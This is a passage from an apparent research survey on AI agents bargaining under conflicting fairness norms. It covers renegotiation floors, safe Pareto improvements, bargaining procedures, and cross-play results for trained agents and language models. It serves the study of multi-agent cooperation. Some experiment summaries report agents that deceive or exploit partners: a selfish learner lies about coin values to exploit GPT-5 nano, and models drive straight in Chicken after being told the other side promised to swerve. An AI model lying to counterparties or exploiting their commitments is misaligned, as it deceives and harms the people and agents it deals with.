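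For less extreme norms, the floor can be lower than the bound. For example, a utilitarian player 1 and a Nash player 2 have a bound of (3, 1), but the floor is still (2, 1) because it uses each player's lowest payoff from all efficient deals, not just from the two that the norms select. The floor therefore does not depend on how close the parties already are. A fixed utilitarian policy and an alternating Nash policy give average payoffs of (2, 0.5), and raising these to the floor adds only 0.5 for player 2.

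In some games the guarantee is worthless. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky uses, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 while the defector gets 5, and this outcome is Pareto-optimal. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), although mutual defection gives both players 2. The guarantee is useful in games like the running game, where the worst efficient deal is still much better than breakdown.

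Renegotiating up to the floor doesn't reward a partner for abandoning a player's norm. If player 1 insists on joint Bach, player 2 gets 1 whether it goes along or insists on joint Stravinsky and then renegotiates. Player 1 gets 2 whether it goes along with an egalitarian partner or insists on Bach and then renegotiates. A more generous offer, such as the even mix, would reward a partner for abandoning the norm.

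More rounds of renegotiation do not raise the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for programs that renegotiate any fixed number of times, starting each round from the previous result, even if every round makes both players strictly better off. If each player expects the other to accept almost any deal in the final round, each concedes as little as it can before then, and both may end up with hardly more than the Pareto meet minimum. In the running game, they could finish at (2.01, 1.01). This is a worst case, and players with other beliefs might agree on the even mix, but subjective equilibrium alone does not guarantee them more than the Pareto meet minimum.

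### When nobody fears a collision

The floor removes the penalty for insisting but does not reward it. In the menu game, where each player either insists on its favourite welfare function or accepts both, two players who insist normally get nothing. If they can renegotiate to (2, 1), the game changes as follows.

| | Player 2 insists on {IA} | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on {U} | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
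| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Insisting now gets each player the same as accepting both if the partner insists, and more if the partner is flexible. Neither player therefore has a reason to be flexible, and if both insist they get (2, 1). Without the floor, they got about (2.67, 1.33) in the equilibrium where each insisted one time in three. A guarantee against the worst outcome can thus leave both players worse off if it changes what they demand.

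This shows how the assumption about punishment could fail. A partner who accepted joint Bach only to avoid a breakdown could stop accepting it, without losing anything, once it saw that player 1 would fall back to (2, 1). That possibility does not contradict the theorem, which compares programs while holding beliefs about the partner fixed. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which plausible conditions would violate their assumptions.

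A program could refuse to renegotiate with partners who make tougher demands of programs that renegotiate than of programs that don't. It might detect this difference by reading the partner's code, but the code would not show whether the partner's principal chose a tougher default for everyone because it expected renegotiation to limit the damage from any conflict. To rule that out, principals would have to fix their demands before they knew that renegotiation would be available, or somehow show that the prospect had not influenced them.

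### Agreeing on how to settle disagreements

Both players would like to do better than the floor. To do so, they need a rule for resolving their disagreement, which Stastny and colleagues call a higher-order norm. Each such norm has its own test for deviations, so a policy can wrongly classify a partner with a different higher-order norm as cheating.

The players can also repeat their original dispute when choosing a rule to settle it. Suppose player 1 suggests favoring whichever player has more to lose. Player 1 would lose 2 by moving from joint Bach to joint Stravinsky, while player 2 would lose only 1 by moving the other way, so this rule selects joint Bach. Player 2 might suggest protecting whichever player would end up with the least, which selects joint Stravinsky. These two rules restate the utilitarian and egalitarian principles.

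Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about the axioms behind different bargaining solutions. This could help in the running game. If both players accepted scale invariance, they would have to give up the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would both select the even mix. But compared with their favourite deals, player 1's payoff would fall by 1 and player 2's by 0.5, so a player who foresees this has an incentive to reject the axiom.

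### Bargaining over bargaining solutions

Players who have not agreed on axioms could submit their preferred solutions to a procedure that resolves the conflict. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (Van Damme, 1986) analyses one in which each player proposes a bargaining solution, a rule that selects a deal from any set of possible deals. If the two solutions select different deals, the procedure removes every deal that gives a player more than that player's own solution would. It then applies both solutions to the remaining deals, and repeats these steps until the solutions agree. It is best for both players to propose the Nash solution under this procedure.

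The tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country shows why. Suppose the Union proposes the Nash rule, which gives the Union about 0.67, and the candidate proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives the candidate about 0.62. After the procedure removes all deals that give either side more than these amounts, the Nash rule selects the same deal as before, because it satisfies contraction independence. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on each side's largest possible gain, and the candidate's has fallen further than the Union's, so the rule now gives the candidate only 0.60. Further rounds lower this to 0.59, then 0.58, and eventually to the amount the Nash rule gave the candidate at the start.

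If both had proposed the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each would have received 0.62, but the Union could then have gained by switching to the Nash rule. The candidate gains nothing by switching away from the Nash rule. The procedure therefore favours a rule whose outcome does not change when other possible deals are removed. Someone who thinks, as Luce and Raiffa did, that losing those deals should matter has good reason to reject both the procedure and the rule.

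The procedure also fails to settle the running game's main dispute. A utilitarian player 1 claims 4 and an egalitarian player 2 claims 2. No feasible deal gives either player more than they claim, so the procedure removes no deals and the two solutions never come closer. An egalitarian and a Nash bargainer would also fail to agree, since both rules satisfy contraction independence and both players' favourite deals survive. The procedure can work only if the players have already limited themselves to a narrower class of solutions.

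Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, propose another procedure, in which players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or pursue them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The players reach the Nash solution if the procedure allows no revisions and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it allows all revisions. In the tariff negotiation, the Union would therefore prefer a procedure without revisions, and the candidate would prefer one with them.

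So the disagreement over welfare functions becomes a disagreement over which procedure to use, but this second disagreement can be smaller. Possible tariffs range from 0 to 1, and the choice between these two versions of the procedure changes the tariff by only about 0.05. In the running game the choice makes no difference, because the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide. The difficult step is getting a utilitarian and an egalitarian to accept either version, since each would be giving up their favourite deal.

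That step is easier before the parties know which role they will have. If each company is equally likely to be player 1 or player 2 in the running game, its expected payoff is 2.5 from joint Bach, 2.25 from the even mix and 2 from joint Stravinsky. Both companies then expect to gain most from joint Bach, though one that values equality for its own sake might still object. Companies that release systems into many different games are partly in this position. But they would have to agree before either had committed to a norm, and companies that train their systems separately may never discuss it.

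### Current research on safe improvements

Safe improvements could also help parties choose a procedure. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game two other people will play. Whether Chicken is better for the players than a trivial game that pays each of them five dollars depends on how they would play Chicken. But sometimes one game is better than another no matter how the players would play them. The same method can compare mechanisms that have several equilibria, so parties might agree to discard a wasteful negotiating procedure without first agreeing on what its outcome would have been.

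The players would still have to choose among the improvements. In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often different methods find a safe improvement, using 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Side payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable when the players used written choices and lotteries. But payments tended to make bargaining over the improvements harder, because they let one player gain at the other's expense. The older method of giving representatives artificial goals tended to produce easier bargaining problems.

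The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates this line of work to unpublished research by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and lists an agenda for 2026, part of which concerns current AI models. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for finding cases where a model's behaviour or reasoning is clearly incompatible with safe Pareto improvements. In the Scheduling Game, an unconditional commitment to slot 1 would be incompatible in this way, because a program that ignores its partner's code can never renegotiate.

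## Evidence from trained agents

Anyone can write an always-Bach policy by hand, but a company is more likely to train its system, and trained policies might accommodate a partner better. Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training small agents for different welfare functions and then pairing them. These agents are primitive by current standards, but the experiments match the theory more closely than later work with language models because the two sides actually aim for different outcomes on principle.

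### Two ways to train a cooperator

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced a learning method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) in 2017. It trains a pair of cooperative policies that maximise the sum of payoffs, and a separate punishment policy. During play, the agent compares what its partner earns with what the partner would have earned by cooperating, and adds the difference to a running debit. If the debit grows too large, the agent punishes for long enough to cancel the partner's gain and then returns to cooperation.

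Stastny and colleagues generalised the method so that the cooperative policies can maximise any welfare function w, and called the result amTFT(w). The original punisher pursues its own reward, but they made the punishment harsher by having the punisher minimise the partner's reward instead.

They used two welfare functions, the utilitarian sum and an inequity-averse function,

w^IA = V₁ + V₂ − β E[ |e₁ − e₂| ],

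where e_i is a running total of player i's recent rewards and β is the size of the penalty for inequality. In the running game, joint Bach produces one more point per round than joint Stravinsky, but it also leaves the players 3 points apart. If each point of inequality in a round costs more than a third of a point, the function selects joint Stravinsky, just as the egalitarian function does. In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues say that they chose these two functions largely for convenience, since ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise them directly.

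Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed and adjusts its own parameters θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁. A LOLA learner assumes that the partner is learning too, and tries to influence what the partner learns. Player 1's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇_θ₁ V₁ + δη (∇_θ₂ V₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₁ ∇_θ₂ V₂,

where δ and η are step sizes. The middle term is ordinary learning. The final term measures how a change in player 1's policy would alter the partner's next learning step, and how much that step would help player 1. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA tends to find tit-for-tat, because a partner who faces reciprocity learns to cooperate.

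### Results in the running game

The draft reports the following average payoffs per round in the repeated running game, from 40 training runs of each method.

| Policies | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT, utilitarian, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, inequity-averse, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
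| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, separate runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Training amTFT policies separately reduced their performance only slightly when they shared a welfare function. When their welfare functions differed, they never met at either concert, and their payoffs were well below (2, 1), the upper bound for insisting policies.

Mutual punishment did not cause this failure. A partner gains nothing by causing a mismatch, so its debit never grows, and Stastny and colleagues confirm that amTFT did not classify the other norm as defection in this game. The result therefore supports the claim that policies with no way to resolve a disagreement do badly together, but it does not test Proposition 1, in which both players punish.

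LOLA failed for a different reason. Its policies could remember only the previous round, and most runs settled on always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. These are the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash outcomes, so separate runs of the same algorithm followed different norms by chance. Cross-play roughly halved both players' payoffs, to almost what they would get in the game's third equilibrium, where both choose at random. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair of separately trained LOLA policies cooperated.

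The amTFT policies separate cleanly partly because Stastny and colleagues discarded some runs that were supposed to maximise the sum of payoffs but learned to meet at Stravinsky instead. Discarding them is reasonable in an experiment about known differences in norms. But a company could train a policy that fails in the same way without noticing, particularly in a game where nobody can work out the utilitarian outcome by hand.

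### Scoring cooperation without choosing a standard

To compare results across games, Stastny and colleagues needed a measure of success that did not favour one side's welfare function. Their normalised score takes whichever function in a set 𝒲 rates the result most highly:

NormalizedScore(π) = max over w in 𝒲 of [w(π) − w(π^d)] / [max over π′ of w(π′) − w(π^d)],

where π^d is a profile in which cooperation has failed. In the running game, both concerts score 1 because each is the best outcome under one of the two functions, and a mismatch scores 0. An even mix achieves 4.5 of the possible 5 on the utilitarian sum, or 0.9, although the Nash function would rate it best.

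The score shows whether the players cooperated but not which one gave way. If player 1 gives way every time and follows player 2 to Stravinsky, the score is still 1. It therefore measures robustness but not exploitation.

By this measure, cross-play between separately trained agents usually succeeded in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players therefore cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they did not.

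### The asymmetric Coin Game

The second of those bargaining problems, Stastny and colleagues' asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, is a better test than the running game because a partner can profit by breaking a norm. Two coins appear on the grid at a time. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the same colour can collect a Disagreement coin.

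The utilitarian optimum is to collect every Cooperation coin. Under an inequity-averse welfare function, the player who gains less from those coins can occasionally take a Disagreement coin without retaliation. The table gives the normalised scores of amTFT policies in cross-play.

| | Player 2: utilitarian | Player 2: inequity-averse | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
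| Player 1: inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Player 1: both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Stastny and colleagues do not label the players in this table. Elsewhere in the paper they list player 1's set of welfare functions first, so the rows most likely stand for player 1. The labels matter because the two pairings with different functions have very different scores, 0.12 and 0.92.

If player 1 is also the one who gains more from Cooperation coins, the insisting pairing, in which each player follows the welfare function whose outcome it prefers, scores 0.12, and the conceding pairing scores 0.92. The paper does not offer this explanation, but it fits the way amTFT detects defection. In the insisting pairing, player 2 takes Disagreement coins, which its inequity-averse norm permits but player 1's utilitarian policy does not. Player 2 gains by this, so the debit grows and player 1 punishes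 by blocking the coins. Stastny and colleagues did observe such punishment in this game.

In the conceding pairing, player 1 would let player 2 take some Disagreement coins, but player 2, following a utilitarian policy, does not take them. Each player departs from the other's norm only by taking less than that norm allows. The debit counts the partner's gains, so such departures cannot increase it and neither player punishes.

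One would also expect two conceding policies to score highly if the bound on cross-play does not cover them. The table does not prove that they exceeded the bound, because it gives one combined score instead of each player's payoff.

Flexible policies scored between 0.69 and 0.95. In the insisting pairing, making player 1 flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.91, while making player 2 flexible raises it only to 0.69. This also fits the explanation, because a flexible player 1 checks for a difference in norms before it punishes, whereas a flexible player 2 may start with the inequity-averse function and be punished by player 1 until it switches. Flexibility therefore seems to help most in the player that would otherwise punish.

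Replacing player 1's inequity-averse policy with a flexible one did not help in every case. Against a utilitarian partner, it lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.85. The table has no standard errors, and two utilitarian policies from separate runs score only 0.82 together, so differences of this size may be noise.

### What the 2021 experiments leave out

The agents knew each other's rewards. LOLA needs this information during training, and amTFT also needs it during play to calculate what a partner gains by deviating. A company whose system negotiates with a rival's would rarely have this information, and the rival would have reasons to misstate its preferences.

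The flexible agents could choose between only two welfare functions, both supplied by the experimenters, and a hand-written rule determined when they switched. An agent that guessed wrong therefore had only one alternative to try. The experiments do not show how well an agent would recognise an unfamiliar norm.

The LOLA results for the asymmetric Coin Game provide little evidence about disagreement over norms, because the policies were so similar. Nearly all of them were close to the egalitarian outcome, and Stastny and colleagues labelled those slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian. As expected with such similar groups, cross-play between them was only a little worse than play within them. The researchers also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins.

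A larger gap is that Stastny and colleagues did not train new partners against the flexible agents to see how much a partner could gain by exploiting them. Their experiments therefore show that flexible policies are more robust, but the case that these policies are exploitable rests on the menu game's payoffs and the equilibrium argument.

### Letting a learner choose its welfare function

Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, tried to replace the hand-written choice of a welfare function with a learned one. They observe that LOLA and several related methods approximate a Stackelberg strategy, which is the best choice for a player who expects the partner to observe it and then respond selfishly. In Chicken, that choice is to drive straight, since the partner should swerve. If both players reason this way, both drive straight, and in the paper's version of the game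 each gets −100 instead of the expected 1.

The running game has the same problem. A Stackelberg player 1 chooses Bach and a Stackelberg player 2 chooses Stravinsky, so they fail to coordinate. Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental when the players' Stackelberg strategies do not form an equilibrium.

Their alternative keeps the assumption about the partner but changes the goal. If y*(x) is the partner's selfish best response to x, a player chooses

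x* = arg max over x of w(x, y*(x)).

When w is the player's own reward, this is the ordinary Stackelberg strategy. Levi and colleagues also consider the smaller of the two rewards and a "fairness" function, −|R₁ − R₂|, where R₁ and R₂ are the players' rewards. The fairness function is a poor measure of welfare on its own, because it rates (0, 0) as highly as (2, 2), but it can be useful for choosing between equilibria. A combination of strategies chosen in this way is called a welfare equilibrium, and it need not be a Nash equilibrium.

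In each episode, the Welfare Function Search algorithm picks one of the available welfare functions, trains a policy for it, and records the player's own reward. Functions that yielded high rewards become more likely to be picked again. In Chicken, the algorithm learned to pursue its own reward against a simple learner that gives way. Against a copy of itself, it instead chose a mixture of the egalitarian and fairness functions, and both copies avoided the crash.

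Levi and colleagues also calculated the payoffs when players use different functions in the Tandem Game. Two selfish players get −30 each. A selfish player gets −6.24 against an egalitarian one, who gets −11.24. Any combination of the egalitarian and fairness functions gives both players 0. So players can use different welfare functions without either losing by it, and a player does better by dropping the selfish goal whatever the other does.

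This is more favourable than the menu game, where insisting on one function yields a higher payoff against a flexible partner than being flexible does. The outcome of the running game would also depend heavily on which functions are included. If player 2 could choose only between its own reward and the egalitarian function, both would lead it to Stravinsky, and player 1 would learn to follow. Adding the utilitarian sum would give player 2 a function that leads to Bach, but the two players would then be choosing between a Bach function and a Stravinsky function, with the same payoffs as in the original game. Learning might settle on either, depending on which happened to be rewarded early.

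Welfare Function Search also uses welfare functions only as a means to its own reward, and it drops any that yield too little. This may suit a selfish principal, but not one who chose a welfare function because it seemed right.

### Pairing language models

Language models start a game with far more knowledge than these small agents, including knowledge of human conventions. They are also harder to use as evidence here, because a general-purpose model may not follow any welfare function consistently, whereas the experimenters in 2021 knew which one each agent followed.

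Cobben and colleagues compared self-play and cross-play among 15 models in the high-stakes scenarios of GT-HarmBench. Pairs of different models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for two copies of the same model. The difference varied by game.

| Game | Cross-play minus self-play, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −13 |
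| Coordination | −8 |
| Stag Hunt | −7 |
| Chicken | −1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | +6 |

The most cooperative models lost the most when paired with other models instead of copies of themselves. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 88 to 67 per cent, mainly because partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not return its cooperation. Grok 4.1 Fast, which seldom cooperated, rose from 35 to 39 per cent. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since all the models face much the same pool of partners and those that score highest with their own copies have the most room to drop.

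In Battle of the Sexes, the symmetric relative of the running game, pairing different models helped. The players match only if one insists on its preferred option and the other concedes. Two copies of one model often both insist, while different models are less likely to make the same mistake. GPT-5.2 did 22 points better with other models than with itself. The mixed pairs in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* also did better than self-play when goals conflicted strongly. As the goals became more compatible, the benefit shrank and weaker models began to hold back stronger partners.

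The upper bound does not rule out such gains, because these models' self-play need not be an equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues also do not test a clash of welfare functions. They use these functions only to score outcomes and do not train any model to maximise them. Their three measures can differ only in Chicken, and even there, an outcome in which one side gives way has a strictly higher sum than mutual cooperation in only 6 per cent of the Chicken scenarios, or about 23 of the benchmark's 1,535 scenarios. The models also never interacted. Each answered once without knowing who its partner was, so Cobben and colleagues could produce the cross-play results by recombining answers from self-play. Such an experiment cannot show a policy recognising another norm, adapting to it or punishing it.

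Coordination can depend heavily on the story around a game. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the Battle of the Sexes scenarios and left only the payoffs and neutral labels, Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate with a copy of itself fell from 68 to about 11 per cent, and GPT-5.1's fell from 54 to about 14 per cent. Something in the scenarios had helped two copies settle on the same option, but separately trained systems may not respond to such cues in the same way. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may be out of date.

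### When a partner promises to yield

In another GT-HarmBench experiment, Cobben and colleagues told models playing Chicken that the other player had promised to swerve or had signed a binding contract to do so. Many then drove straight, and because both players had received this assurance, crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with promises and 38 per cent with contracts. As the argument about flexible policies predicts, the models took advantage of a partner's visible commitment to give way, and they did not have to learn this from experience.

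A mediator who recommended an action to each side worked much better, raising the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points across all the games. But the experimenters had already used the Nash product to choose which outcome the mediator would recommend. Two companies that disagree about welfare would first have to agree on the mediator's standard.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a new agent specifically to exploit a fixed policy, a test that the 2021 experiments lacked. Their main game is Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Neither knows at first who values the coins more. Each player sends one message and then claims a number of coins, and afterwards both learn who values them more. The total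 payoff is highest when that player gets all the coins, and each player has the higher value half the time on average.

Agents trained only for their own reward learned to claim everything. Agents trained for the sum of rewards cooperated perfectly with each other, but the selfish agents exploited them. A principal can therefore train a policy that does as well as possible in utilitarian self-play but has no defence against selfish agents.

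Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA. LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment instead uses a learner's own past gains and its partner's present gains to adjust how strongly the learner reinforces each action. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and almost always defected against defectors.

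In a single run, a selfish agent training against a fixed GPT-5 nano began to exploit it after about 150 steps, sometimes by lying about who valued the coins more. New selfish learners training against fixed Advantage Alignment agents found nothing better than cooperating, on average over six runs, but Piche and colleagues had chosen the six of their eight trained agents that cooperated best. Training may also miss a profitable deviation, so the result is good evidence that these agents resist exploitation, but it doesn't prove an equilibrium.

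Trust-and-Split does not involve a dispute over fairness, however. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each player receives 50 per round on average, compared with 27.5 from equal division. Over many rounds, this arrangement is therefore better by both the sum and the minimum of the players' rewards. The training runs vary the objective between selfishness and total reward, but they do not test one defensible standard of fairness against another.

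The same reciprocity could cause trouble with a partner that has a different idea of a fair division. In a related game without messages, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to a grim trigger, so one defection could lead to lasting retaliation. Such a partner might set off this retaliation by accident. This seems to have happened in the asymmetric Coin Game, where a utilitarian policy with a good defence against cheats scored 0.12 with an inequity-averse partner.

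### Dividing the table without talking

People often avoid such clashes because one division stands out. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can do this too. In their Bargaining Table game, two players have positions on a nine-by-nine board with several valuable disks. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value. Any complete agreement is an equilibrium, including one that gives every disk to the same player, but the obvious solution is to give each disk to the closer player.

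Aharon and colleagues paired two GPT-oss models with people's recorded choices. They also tested the models with instructions to be greedy or cooperative. The table gives average payoffs.

| Model and instruction | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, plain | 18.81 | 28.47 |
| GPT-oss-20B, greedy | 15.00 | 25.25 |
| GPT-oss-20B, cooperative | 18.10 | 29.93 |
| GPT-oss-120B, plain | 32.03 | 28.53 |
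| GPT-oss-120B, greedy | 31.51 | 27.32 |
| GPT-oss-120B, cooperative | 32.89 | 29.10 |

The larger model raised its partner's payoff considerably without lowering its own, mostly by avoiding disputes. Longer reasoning made little difference to either side. Greedy play was unprofitable because the people had generally claimed the disks nearest to them, and the model lost money whenever it contested one.

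This gives some reason for optimism about bargaining problems that contain an obvious compromise. But the running game has no equivalent of distance on a board, and an instruction to be greedy is not a welfare function. Even players who want the same thing may differ in which option stands out to them. In separate coordination tests, Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched each other's answers more often than models from different families did.

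The recorded partners also could not react to the model. A greedy model lost by contesting disks that people had already claimed, but people who knew they were facing a greedy model might have yielded some of those disks. They would have faced the same decision as player 2's principal in the menu game, who must choose whether to insist after learning that the other side will not give way.
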